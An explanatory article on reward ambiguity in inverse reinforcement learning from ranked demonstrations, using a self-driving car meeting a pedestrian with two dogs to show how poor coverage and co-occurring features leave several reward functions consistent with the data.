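# Reward ambiguity from incomplete trajectory data: why several reward functions fit the same demonstrations

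## How a reward is learned from ranked trajectories

Reward ambiguity arises when an AI system learns its goal from recorded behaviour and the recordings fit more than one goal. The goal is a reward function, a rule that gives each state of the world a number, and the system tries to maximise the total. Two reward functions can give the same numbers to every state in the recordings but different numbers to a state the recordings lack. A car or robot that has learned the wrong function may behave well until it reaches that state.

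Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that dates from around 2000, infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) studied a version in which the recorded behaviour is flawed, so people rank the recordings from better to worse. The recordings also cover only some of the states that the system will meet.

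### States, features and total reward

For a self-driving car crossing a town, a state describes the car's position, its speed and what is on the road around it at one moment. In each state the car can take one of several actions, such as braking or turning left, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. It also has a reward function R and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected total reward.

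A real street has too much detail for designers to assign a reward to each state separately, so they describe states by features, the properties on which the reward can depend. Suppose the two features are whether the car is tailgating and whether it is hesitating at a clear junction. The simplest kind of reward is a weighted sum, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w contains a weight for each. Suppose the passengers' intended reward, the one that expresses what they want, gives tailgating a weight of −2 and hesitation a weight of −1.

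A trajectory is the sequence of states a car passed through on one trip, logged here every ten seconds. Its total reward R(τ) is the sum of the rewards of its states. Trip A has three hesitating states and no tailgating, so it totals −3. Trip B has two tailgating states and no hesitation, so it totals −4. A trip with neither fault would total 0, but nobody has recorded one.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

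Choosing the reward's weights by hand is hard. A designer would have to list every behaviour that matters on the road and then decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs (Alexander, 2018, *Learning from humans*, The Gradient). Inverse reinforcement learning instead takes the behaviour as given and looks for a reward that the behaviour maximises.

Learning a reward is attractive because the reward can apply in places the expert never went. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of learning to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A system that copies actions may learn to turn right at one particular intersection, and can fail at one the expert never visited. A system that learns a reward may pick up a preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies on any street. If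 the learned reward is wrong, its errors also carry over to new streets.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, already saw that the answer is not unique. They called the difficulty degeneracy: for any observed policy there is a large set of reward functions that make it optimal. Their own optimality condition makes this plain. Label the actions so that the observed policy takes action 1 in every state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

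(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R now lists the reward for each state, P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities under action 1 and another action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to a car that follows the observed policy. The condition therefore requires action 1 to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. If every reward is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds whatever the driver did.

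Watching the driver for longer does not resolve the ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere fits the results of any sequence of experiments, because every policy does equally well under it.

Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by choosing, among the rewards that make the observed policy optimal, one that puts the largest gap between the observed action and the next best, and whose values are small and mostly zero. Later researchers chose other tie-breakers. A tie-breaker makes the output unique but adds no evidence about what the driver wanted, and the 2026 review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still describes the problem as ill-posed.

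### Why researchers turned to rankings

A second weakness, which Ng and Russell also named as an open problem, is that real demonstrators are not optimal. Suppose an algorithm assumes that the driver in trip A was an expert who could have crossed those junctions at once. The trip is then optimal only under rewards that give hesitation a weight of zero or more, so the learned reward encourages it or, at best, doesn't penalize it.

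A demonstrator's mistaken beliefs mislead the algorithm in the same way as poor skill. The forum post *Data for IRL* describes a person who takes a longer route because they don't know about a shortcut. An algorithm that assumes they knew about it may conclude that something along the longer route is rewarding. Statistical versions of the method relax the assumption that demonstrators act optimally, but they still have this problem. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that maximum likelihood estimation tends to assign high reward to whatever the demonstrators did often, even when it was not the best thing to do.

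A further reason for doubt in driving is that people may be unable to demonstrate what they want. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers with four driving styles, one of which was, unknown to them, their own. They tended to prefer a style more defensive than their own. They also tended to believe that the style they preferred was theirs, but the style they thought was their own correlated little with their actual style. The sample was small and nobody sat in a real car, but the result is evidence against treating a person's driving as a statement of their wishes.

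Comparing two trips is easier than driving a perfect one. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) relied on this in T-REX, the method they introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They wrote that earlier methods looked for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, whereas theirs looks for one that explains the ranking. A passenger can prefer trip A to trip B without endorsing trip A. The ranking only requires that trip A's three hesitating states be penalized less in total than trip B's two tailgating ones, and a reward that meets this requirement may well score some unrecorded third trip above both. A system trained on that reward can therefore drive better than anyone it learned from. Rankings also rule out the zero reward, which gives all trips the same total and so cannot explain a preference between them.

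Learning from rankings does not always work better than learning from unranked demonstrations. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, compared the two approaches on randomly generated grid worlds. With more than five demonstrations, the ranking method did about as well with flawed demonstrations as the older Bayesian method did with the same number of optimal ones. When all the demonstrations were optimal, the researchers had to create rankings by pairing them with random behaviour ranked as worse, and the older method did clearly better. Kim and colleagues add that when two demonstrators are equally good at different tasks, a ranking method has no order to learn from.

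### The ranking likelihood

A ranked dataset is a list of pairs of trajectories, each with a label for the better one. People make mistakes and have close calls, so the usual methods treat a label as a noisy sign of the difference in total reward. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the two trajectories, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(τ₁ preferred) = exp(βR(τ₁)) / (exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))).

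Statisticians devised the Bradley–Terry model in 1952 for paired comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) used it to train reward functions from people's choices between short video clips. The difference between two clips' total rewards predicts how often people choose one over the other. The paper compares this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The model is now the standard basis for the reward models used to train chatbots (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

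The nonnegative number β expresses confidence in the labels. Under the intended reward, trip A totals −3 and trip B −4. With β = 1, the probability that a passenger prefers A is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴), or about 0.73. With β = 0 it is one half, and the labels carry no information. With β = 3 it rises to 0.95, and with β = 10 a passenger would almost never choose B. Only the product of β and the difference in reward matters, so multiplying all the weights by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, and a value of β means little unless the scale of the weights is fixed.

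For a whole dataset D, the likelihood P(D | R) is the product of these probabilities over all the pairs. Computing it takes only two sums per pair, whereas older Bayesian methods had to solve a full planning problem for every candidate reward to find the optimal behaviour under it. With a linear reward, the features need to be counted only once, because trip A has three hesitations and trip B has two tailgatings whatever the weights. Brown, Coleman and colleagues drew 100,000 candidate rewards in about five minutes on a laptop, while the older method needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor for a single one.

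### The posterior and its most probable member

Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior, the probability of each reward function given the data: P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R). The prior, P(R), expresses beliefs about the reward before seeing the rankings.

A small case shows what it looks like. Let each of the two weights be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, which makes 25 candidate rewards, and let all 25 be equally probable at first. The dataset has two rankings. Passengers prefer trip A to trip B, and they prefer a trip C, with one hesitating state and no tailgating, to trip A. With β = 1 the five most probable rewards are these:

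| Weight on tailgating | Weight on hesitation | Likelihood of the two rankings | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0.64 | 22% |
| −2 | 0 | 0.49 | 17% |
| −1 | 0 | 0.44 | 15% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 9% |
| −1 | −1 | 0.24 | 8% |

The intended reward has the highest probability, but it is less than a quarter. Two rewards that do not penalize hesitation are almost as probable. Even the zero reward retains some probability, because it gives each label a probability of one half. Each additional ranking halves the zero reward's likelihood, which falls to about one in a million after twenty rankings.

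A car needs one reward to act on, and people commonly choose the most probable one in the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Mahmud and colleagues start from this estimate. T-REX doesn't compute a posterior and returns a single neural network that fits the rankings well. Brown, Coleman and colleagues tried both the MAP reward and the average over the posterior. In the table, keeping only the MAP reward happens to give the right answer, but the car then has no record that the other 24 candidates together had 78% of the probability.

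### The data-consistent set and its size

Setting probabilities aside gives a cleaner view of what the rankings establish. Mahmud and colleagues define the data-consistent set Δ(D) as all the reward functions that give the better trajectory of every ranked pair the higher total:

Δ(D) = {R : R(τ₁) > R(τ₂) for every pair in D in which τ₁ ranks above τ₂}.

They connect it with the posterior by letting β grow without limit, which amounts to trusting every label completely. The probability of any reward that reverses a ranking then falls to zero. (A reward that scores both trips of a pair exactly equal escapes, because its probability for that label stays at one half. When weights can take any value, such ties occupy no volume, and the exception does not matter.)

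Reward ambiguity is the number of candidate rewards that fit the rankings, or the volume of the set they form if the weights vary continuously. Before any ranking, the example has an ambiguity of 25. Ranking trip A over trip B leaves 12 candidates, some of which reward the car for hesitating. Ranking C over A rules those out and leaves only the intended reward. If the weights instead vary continuously within a circle centered on zero, the first ranking removes half of the circle's area, and the second leaves about 9% of the original area.

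Two rankings were enough here because the trips contained every feature that mattered and showed each one separately. Mahmud and colleagues study datasets that lack one of these properties. The first problem is poor coverage, which means that the data include too narrow a range of states and feature combinations. Suppose we add a third feature, ice on the road, but all the recorded trips took place in summer. The weight on ice can take any of its five values without changing a ranking, so five rewards fit the data, and two of them favour driving on ice. A thousand more summer trips would not rule out any of the five.

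The second fault is co-occurring features, which always appear together in the data. If the example used speeding instead of ice, and every driver who tailgated was also speeding at the time, the rankings would constrain only the sum of the two weights. Seven rewards would fit, and one of them would put the whole penalty on speeding. A car that learned this reward would rank every recorded trip correctly, but would have no reason to keep its distance when driving within the speed limit.

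## The pedestrian with two dogs: four rewards that fit the same driving data

Mahmud and colleagues use a street scene to show poor coverage and co-occurring features together. A self-driving car approaches a pedestrian walking two dogs. In the recorded trips, the driver always stops when a person is crossing with dogs. Dogs are usually out with their owners, so the recordings may not include a dog on its own, and the car has to infer what the driver was stopping for.

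Four reward functions fit these recordings, and all of them give the same negative reward for failing to stop in this scene:

- R1 rewards stopping for pedestrians and takes no account of dogs.
- R2 rewards stopping for pedestrians with dogs.
- R3 rewards stopping for pedestrians or dogs, together or apart.
- R4 rewards stopping for any object, including leaves or a plastic bag.

The intended reward is R3. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *REVEALE*, an earlier workshop version of the work, describe it as the demonstrator's true intent. Nothing in the recordings favours it, because a person with dogs is at once a pedestrian, a dog, the two together and an object on the road. The four rewards lead to different behaviour only in scenes that the recordings lack:

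| Reward function | Person with dogs | Person alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: pedestrians | Stop | Stop | Drive on | Drive on |
| R2: pedestrians with dogs | Stop | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |
| R3: pedestrians or dogs (intended) | Stop | Stop | Stop | Drive on |
| R4: any object | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Two of the missing scenes would be enough to identify R3. If people ranked stopping for a lone dog above driving on, that would rule out R1 and R2, and if they also ranked driving past a bag above stopping for it, that would rule out R4.

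R2 differs from R1 only when a person is alone, and a single ranking that puts stopping for that person above driving on would contradict R2. R2 therefore fits only if the recordings also lack anyone crossing without a dog, which is hard to believe of any real street. Mahmud and colleagues use R2 as their example of a reward that the car might pick at random, which may lead it not to stop for unaccompanied dogs. R1 is the more realistic danger because it fits recordings with any number of people crossing alone, and a car that learned it would also drive on when it met a lone dog.

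### What each ranking does to the probabilities

Mahmud and colleagues simulated the scene in a test world called DogWalk but did not assign probabilities to these four rewards. The numbers below are only an illustration, with penalties chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Each ranking compares two short trips past the same obstacle, one in which the car stops and one in which it drives on. Under each reward function, a trip scores −10 if the car drives on when it should stop, −1 if it stops when it should drive on, and 0 otherwise. Each reward starts with a probability of 25%, and β, the confidence in the labels, is 1.

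A ranking that puts stopping for a person with dogs above driving on is equally likely under all four rewards. Each reward scores stopping at 0 and driving on at −10, so the likelihood of the ranking is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.99995. Bayes' rule multiplies each reward's 25% probability by this number and then rescales the four results to add up to 100%, so each reward stays at 25%, even after a million such rankings.

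A ranking that puts stopping for a lone dog above driving on also has a likelihood of 0.99995 under R3 and R4. Under R1 and R2, stopping scores −1 and driving on scores 0, so the likelihood is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 1), or 0.27. Dividing each of the four likelihoods by their total, 2.54, gives 11% each for R1 and R2 and 39% each for R3 and R4.

We can now add a ranking that places driving past a plastic bag above the alternative. Its likelihood is 0.73 under R1, R2 and R3, but only 0.00005 under R4, where driving past the bag scores −10.

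| Rankings in the dataset | R1 | R2 | R3 (intended) | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number with a person and dogs | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The same, plus one with a lone dog | 11% | 11% | 39% | 39% |
| The same, plus one with a plastic bag | 17% | 17% | 65% | 0% |

R1 and R2 rise from 11% to 17% in the last row, even though the bag ranking has nothing to do with dogs. This happens because R4 loses its 39%, which is split among the other three rewards in proportion to their previous shares.

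The penalties make one of the two extra rankings stronger evidence than the other. Under R4, the preferred trip past the bag is worse by ten points, and a labelling mistake of that size is almost impossible in the model. The lone-dog ranking conflicts with R1 and R2 by only one point, and with β = 1 the model assigns a probability of about a quarter to people getting such a close comparison wrong. Two more lone-dog rankings would raise the probability of R3 to 96%. With β = 3, the original two extra rankings would be enough to raise it to 91%. The data-consistent set does not depend on the size of these margins, so by that measure the ambiguity falls from four rewards to two and then to one.

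Rankings about a person alone would help much less. A large number of them would eliminate R2 and leave R1, R3 and R4 with a probability of one third each. The probability that the correct reward has the car keep driving when it meets a lone dog would fall only from a half to a third.

A car with nothing but the original recordings has a four-way tie for the most probable reward. If it breaks the tie at random, it has one chance in four of getting the intended reward. (It could instead plan with all four at once, an approach that researchers have tried in a grid world called LavaLand.)

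### What the wrong rewards would do on the road

A car with R1 would drive well until it met a dog without a person. In the illustration, the car loses a point if it stops for that dog, so it would drive on even if it had time and room to brake. A car with R2 would do the same when it met a person without a dog. That error is far worse, but testers would discover it at the first such pedestrian, whereas the error in R1 could stay hidden until a dog strayed into the road alone.

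In 2023, a self-driving Waymo car with a safety operator on board killed a small dog in San Francisco. The car had detected the dog but could not avoid it, according to the OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Dog in San Francisco While in Autonomous Mode* (2023). In November 2025, another Waymo car in the city hit a small, unleashed dog, which reportedly had to be put down because of its injuries, according to KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*.

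Neither collision is good evidence of a reward like R1. A car can also hit a dog because it doesn't see the dog or sees it too late to stop. Seeing animals is still hard for some systems. *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* (Popa, 2026) quotes Elon Musk describing the task as avoiding "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". The intended reward would not help a car that cannot see the kitten. To blame the reward, an investigator would have to show that the car recognised the animal in time to stop and drove on anyway, and none of these accounts shows that.

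A car that learns R4 by mistake will stop for the dog because it stops for everything, but needless braking can also injure people. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated sudden braking by Zoox's 258 self-driving vehicles. In NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the investigators concluded that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox conceded in its recall report that the software may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". NHTSA's recall notice (2025) gives two situations in which this could happen: a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind, and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk.

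Zoox attributed some of the braking to a prediction fault, in which the software wrongly expected a collision. A vehicle with R4 would brake for a bag even if it correctly predicted that the bag was harmless, and the danger to whoever was behind it would be the same. Coming to a complete stop can be worse. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in the United States in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance switched on. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so the crashes are evidence only of how dangerous a stationary car can be.

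### Why the missing scenes are hard to record

Two rankings resolve much of the ambiguity in the illustration, and recording how drivers respond to a lone dog and a plastic bag could also help. Mahmud and colleagues accept that more varied trajectories may help to some extent, but they doubt that anyone can collect all the ones that matter.

The simplest obstacle is that drivers rarely meet a dog on its own. Suppose it happens on one trip in 10,000. (This figure is invented, but real driving datasets allow an actual count.) A team that records 1,000 trips would have about a 10% chance of catching at least one such dog, and would need around 30,000 trips for a 95% chance. Most of the extra trips would repeat scenes the team already had.

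A larger dataset may not help if every trip comes from the same place. Mahmud and colleagues mention a car that learns from data collected in one location and then drives in several others. If the data comes from a city where owners keep their dogs on leads, every recorded dog will have a person beside it, no matter how many trips are added. In a village where dogs roam freely, lone dogs are common. The two features co-occur in the data because of a local habit, but the car can't tell that the habit is local.

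The intended reward may also depend on the place. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note that values, preferences and driving culture can differ substantially between regions. They suggest that an ideal design might need many reward functions, or a single one that takes these differences as an input. If so, a ranking that is right for the town where people made it can be wrong for another, and pooling data from many towns would improve coverage but mix labels that reflect different preferences.

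Some scenes are also too dangerous to stage. A ranking requires two trips of different quality, and for a lone dog the obvious worse trip is one in which the car does not stop, which nobody should stage with a live dog. A dummy on a test track avoids the danger, but it takes time to set up, and somebody must think of the scene first.

That last requirement is the hardest to meet. In the workshop paper, Mahmud and colleagues describe a "long tail of novel situations" that no one can predict from demonstrations. Each situation is very rare, but there are so many that a car on the road for long enough will meet some of them. A team can put "lone dog" on its list of scenes to record, but it can't list a scene that no one has thought of.

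Simulation has weakened two of these obstacles since Mahmud and colleagues wrote. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously by early 2026, but the company still described some events as "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality" (Waymo, 2026). It now generates such events with a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Its examples include encounters with an elephant, a lion and a pedestrian in a T. rex costume. Engineers can change a scene with a short written prompt, and the simulator produces the data that the car's cameras and lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, would record.

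The simulator can also replay a recorded drive with different actions, for instance to test whether the car could safely have continued instead of yielding. This would supply the two trips a ranking needs without endangering a dog. Waymo describes the tool as a way to prepare and test its driving software, and doesn't mention using it to collect rankings for a reward. To collect them, people would still have to judge which simulated trip was better, and an engineer would usually have to request the scene. The rarity and danger of a scene therefore matter less than they did in 2023, but foreseeing the right scenes is still difficult. The model learned from far more than Waymo's own drives, so it might produce some useful scenes that nobody requested, but they might not include a lone dog.

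The remaining option is to put the car on the road and learn from what goes wrong. Mahmud and colleagues object that this can be unsafe, costly and slow. An accident in Austin, Texas, in 2026 shows that it can also mean getting data by causing harm. A self-driving Avride car with a safety operator behind the wheel killed a duck that had wandered from her nest near a park lake. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a resident who wrote that the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all". According to The Machine Record's *Mueller resident says an Avride self-driving car ran over*, Avride then reviewed the car's data, replayed the scene several times in simulation and stopped operating on certain streets around the lake.

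### Would a designer not simply think of dogs?

A sceptic may object that nobody would build the car in the example, because any competent designer would think to penalise hitting dogs without waiting for a ranking. This is right for dogs, and Musk's remark about kittens suggests that companies do think about pets.

In the calculation above, the designer's knowledge would be the prior. Suppose the designer gives R3 an initial probability of 70% and each of the other three 10%. All four rewards give the person-with-dogs rankings the same likelihood, so those rankings don't change these probabilities. The car would probably end up with the intended reward, but only because the designer already knew about dogs. How well this works in general depends on how often designers foresee the cases that matter and write them down correctly.

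Published driving rewards give some reason for doubt. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training driving software by reinforcement learning, most from leading conferences and journals. They examined ten closely, usually corresponding with the researchers who wrote them, and then applied eight simple checks. One check is whether the reward agrees with people when everyone would prefer one trajectory to another. Another is whether it leaves out an outcome that matters, since a reward is unaffected by anything it does not measure. R1 would fail both, provided the person checking it thought to try a lone dog.

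Most of the rewards, and often all of them, failed the first three checks. Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded some way of driving instead of the outcome the designers wanted. One penalized changing lanes, for example, which would discourage the car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues reviewed research papers up to 2021, so their results do not show how companies build robotaxis now. The flaws were also more varied than forgetting an animal. But the review does show that specialists who were free to write any reward they liked often wrote one that conflicted with what people want.

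One reason is that a driving reward has to include many things. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. A designer who remembers to add dogs to the list still has to weigh a small risk to a dog against a small risk to the motorcyclist behind.

Testing can catch some omissions, but it also depends on foresight. Knox and colleagues report, from anecdote, that the usual practice is to train a car on a candidate reward, watch how it drives and consider whether the reward might explain any undesirable behaviour. A car with R1 would pass this test in a simulator with no lone dogs. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from a manual method with eight checks. It judged that driving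 is too complex for people to verify by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour, and recommended automatically generating critical scenarios as a first step.

Experiments on reward design have the same difficulty. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards for simplified driving tasks over four rounds. The researchers had no true reward to compare the results with, so they counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. This count leaves out any fault that isn't one of those seven kinds.

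The same problem can also arise when a hand-written reward is compared with an expert's rankings. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people with reinforcement learning experience chose between reward functions to match an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. In one condition, they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert. This score can reveal that a reward misorders the ranked trajectories, but if all 12 showed a person with dogs, R1, R2, R3 and R4 would order them identically and receive the same score.

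A designer could write a broader rule in advance. A rule about "animals" would have covered the duck in Austin, which a rule about "dogs" would not. But it would also cover pigeons and sparrows, and a car that braked hard for every sparrow would endanger the people behind it, as a car with R4 would. The designer would then have to decide which animals justify an emergency stop, at what speed and with how much traffic behind. Rankings are supposed to inform these choices, and recordings of people walking their dogs contain no information about them.

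## What rankings leave undetermined, and how a learner chooses anyway

The dog scene had only four candidate rewards, but a system that learns a reward as a weighted sum of features chooses among infinitely many. We can still use simple geometry to find which differences between them a dataset can reveal.

### What one ranking constrains

Let Φ(τ) be the feature totals of a trajectory, the sum of φ(s) over its states. With a linear reward, the trajectory's total reward is w·Φ(τ). If we list tailgating first and hesitation second, trip A has feature totals of (0, 3) and trip B has (2, 0). Ranking A above B requires

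w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0.

The ranking therefore constrains w only along the difference between the two trips, d = (−2, 3). Adding a vector v perpendicular to d leaves w·d unchanged, so neither the ranking nor its Bradley–Terry probability changes. For example, adding v = (3, 2) turns the intended weights (−2, −1) into (1, 1). Both sets of weights put trip A ahead by one point, but the second rewards the car for tailgating and hesitating.

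A second ranking can reveal this change if its feature difference points in another direction. Ranking trip C above trip A gives d = (0, −2), but the weights (1, 1) score C below A. In general, if there are n features and the feature differences from the rankings span r independent directions, the weights can change in n − r independent directions without affecting any of those rankings.

The earlier examples of ice and speeding each have such an undetermined direction. When all the trips are in summer, every difference has a zero in the ice position, so a change of (0, 0, 1) has no effect. When every tailgater is also speeding, the two entries in each difference are equal, so a change of (1, −1) has no effect.

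### How quickly varied rankings shrink the set

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, estimated how quickly rankings shrink the set of consistent rewards when the weights are confined to a ball around zero. Each ranking makes a flat cut through the centre of the ball and keeps one side. Under some simplifying assumptions, each random ranking removes half of the remaining wrong rewards on average, so about 1/2ᵏ of the wrong rewards are left after k rankings, or 0.1% after ten. Repeating the same ranking ten times still leaves half, because each repeat makes the same cut.

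"Random" here means drawing pairs evenly from all possible trajectories in the environment and ranking them by the true reward, which Brown and colleagues call infeasible in practice. They also assume that equally many rankings contradict each wrong reward. But a reward close to the true one disagrees with it about few pairs, so it is hard to eliminate.

The difference is large when there are few features. Suppose there are two features and the cuts are spread evenly over all directions. A reward whose weights point at an angle θ from the true ones agrees with one ranking with probability 1 − θ/180°. Averaging the k-th power of this probability over all angles gives 1/(k + 1), so ten rankings leave 9% of the original set on average. With three features they leave about 3.5%, and the figure approaches 0.1%, the result of ten halvings, only when there are many features. For evenly spread cuts,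 halving is the fastest average rate possible.

A small volume can also be misleading. If no cut constrains a certain direction, the set can have almost no volume and still stretch from one side of the ball to the other. It could then include both a heavy penalty for hitting dogs and a reward for it.

Brown and colleagues proposed D-REX as a practical substitute for random rankings. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, adds increasingly many random actions, and ranks the noisier trajectories lower. This produces many rankings without human labels. But random steering cannot put a lone dog on a road where there wasn't one. Brown and colleagues suggest that a feature equally common at every noise level probably has no effect on the true reward and can be ignored. A lone dog that never appears is equally common at every level, so a learner following this suggestion would wrongly ignore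 it.

### The chance of a wrong sign

Suppose k features always appear together and all are bad under the intended reward. The rankings imply only that their weights add up to less than zero. If the prior favours no direction, we can calculate how often a reward drawn from the consistent set gives a particular feature a positive weight.

With two features, the chance can be found by drawing a circle, with the weight for driving on at a human on one axis and the weight for driving on at a dog on the other. The rewards whose weights have a negative sum fill half of the circle, or 180°. Within that half, the rewards with a positive weight for the dog fill a 45° wedge, so the chance that the dog's weight is positive is 45/180, or 25%.

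The same method works for any k. Only the feature's own weight and the sum of all the weights matter, so we can look at the plane that contains both directions. The prior favours no direction in that plane either. The wedge has the same angle as the one between the feature's axis and the direction (1, 1, …, 1), whose cosine is 1/√k. This gives

P(wrong sign) = arccos(1/√k)/π = 1/2 − arcsin(1/√k)/π.

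The chance is 25% for two features, 30% for three and 40% for ten, and it approaches one half as k grows. The chance that at least one of the k features has the wrong sign is 50% for two features, 75% for three and 99.8% for ten. This chance is 1 − 2/2ᵏ, because all k weights are negative in one out of 2ᵏ draws from the prior, and half of all draws are consistent with the rankings.

A designer can prevent wrong signs by forbidding any reward for hitting things, but the rankings still wouldn't determine how to divide the penalty, and the dog's share could be close to zero.

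### How the selection rule decides

Learning algorithms rarely choose among consistent rewards at random, but *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes the criterion used by popular algorithms as rather arbitrary. Some maximise a margin, while others select whichever consistent reward the optimiser reaches. In the dog scene, whether the car stops can depend on this criterion.

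Let w_h and w_d be the rewards for driving on when there is a human and when there is a dog, and let stopping score zero. A common rule picks the smallest weights, measured by w_h² + w_d², that put the better trip in each pair ahead by at least one point. If the rankings show a human and a dog only together, they require w_h + w_d ≤ −1, and the smallest such weights are (−½, −½). The car would then stop for a lone dog, because the rule splits the penalty evenly between two features that the rankings don't distinguish.

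Adding rankings in which a person crosses alone introduces the constraint w_h ≤ −1, and the smallest weights become (−1, 0). The penalty for the human now also explains the rankings with dogs, so the rule sets the dog's weight to zero. Even a small penalty for delay would then make the car drive on when a dog crosses alone. The car's behavior gets worse even though the new rankings are all correct and reduce the consistent set from half of the circle to three eighths.

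With the new rankings, a reward drawn at random from the consistent ones is also more likely to have the wrong sign for the dog. The chance rises from 25% to 33% because the rankings eliminate rewards that have the car stop for dogs but not for people, and all of those had the right sign for the dog.

In the earlier calculation with four rewards, rankings about lone pedestrians made the error with a lone dog somewhat less likely because they eliminated R2 (stopping only for pedestrians with dogs). A weighted sum of these two features can't express R2, but it can express a reward that penalises failing to stop for dogs but not failing to stop for people. The effect of extra data therefore depends partly on which rewards the designer allows.

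The rule of smallest weights is the same as the maximum-margin rule, which fixes the overall size of the weights and maximises the smallest lead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that maximum-entropy methods have mostly replaced the maximum-margin rule. These methods assume that people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The counterpart for rankings is the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

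This assumption is about behaviour, so it doesn't help choose between rewards that predict the same behaviour. The learned reward then depends on where the optimiser starts. For a linear reward, the usual method, gradient ascent, moves the weights only along the ranked differences, so any part of the starting weights at right angles to those differences doesn't change unless the designer also penalises large weights. If the weights start at zero and the rankings show people only with dogs, the two penalties grow equally. If the weights start at random values, the initial gap between them remains after training.

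Suppose one ranking in a hundred shows a person with a dog and the rest show a person alone. If both weights start at zero, the learner's first step moves the dog's weight one hundredth as far as the person's. The dog's weight then has the right sign, but the penalty may be too small to outweigh a short delay.

A learner might choose the reward with the fewest non-zero weights, much as Ng and Russell preferred rewards that are mostly zero. One feature is enough to explain the original rankings, so a learner using this simplicity rule puts the whole penalty on either the human or the dog. Once the data include people without dogs, the learner always puts it on the human.

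| Selection rule | Rankings show only people with dogs | Rankings also show people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights, or maximum margin | (−½, −½) | (−1, 0) |
| Fewest non-zero weights | (−1, 0) or (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Bradley–Terry likelihood, starting from zero | Equal penalties | Smaller penalty for the dog |
| Random draw from the consistent set | 25% chance of wrong sign for the dog | 33% chance of wrong sign for the dog |

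Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the reward that minimises the worst possible error in the task at hand. In their example, a driver who is late goes 100 km/h where the limit is 50. The driver may always speed, or may speed only when late. On a day with no hurry, the first explanation predicts 100 km/h and the second predicts 50, so Lazzati and Metelli would choose a reward that predicts 75, which is wrong by at most 25 km/h. This reward matches neither explanation, so it cannot be the true one. Such a compromise makes sense for predicting speed, but it could be dangerous if one explanation had the car swerve left and the other had it swerve right.

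Another experiment simulated a road with balls, squares and triangles on it and used six pieces of feedback to compare always steering left with always steering right. The rewards consistent with that feedback put the advantage of steering left anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. The compromise was the middle of that range, 0.2, and the true value was 0.39. Choosing the middle instead of either end halves the worst possible error, from 1.64 to 0.82. But the range includes zero, so the feedback did not establish which policy was better.

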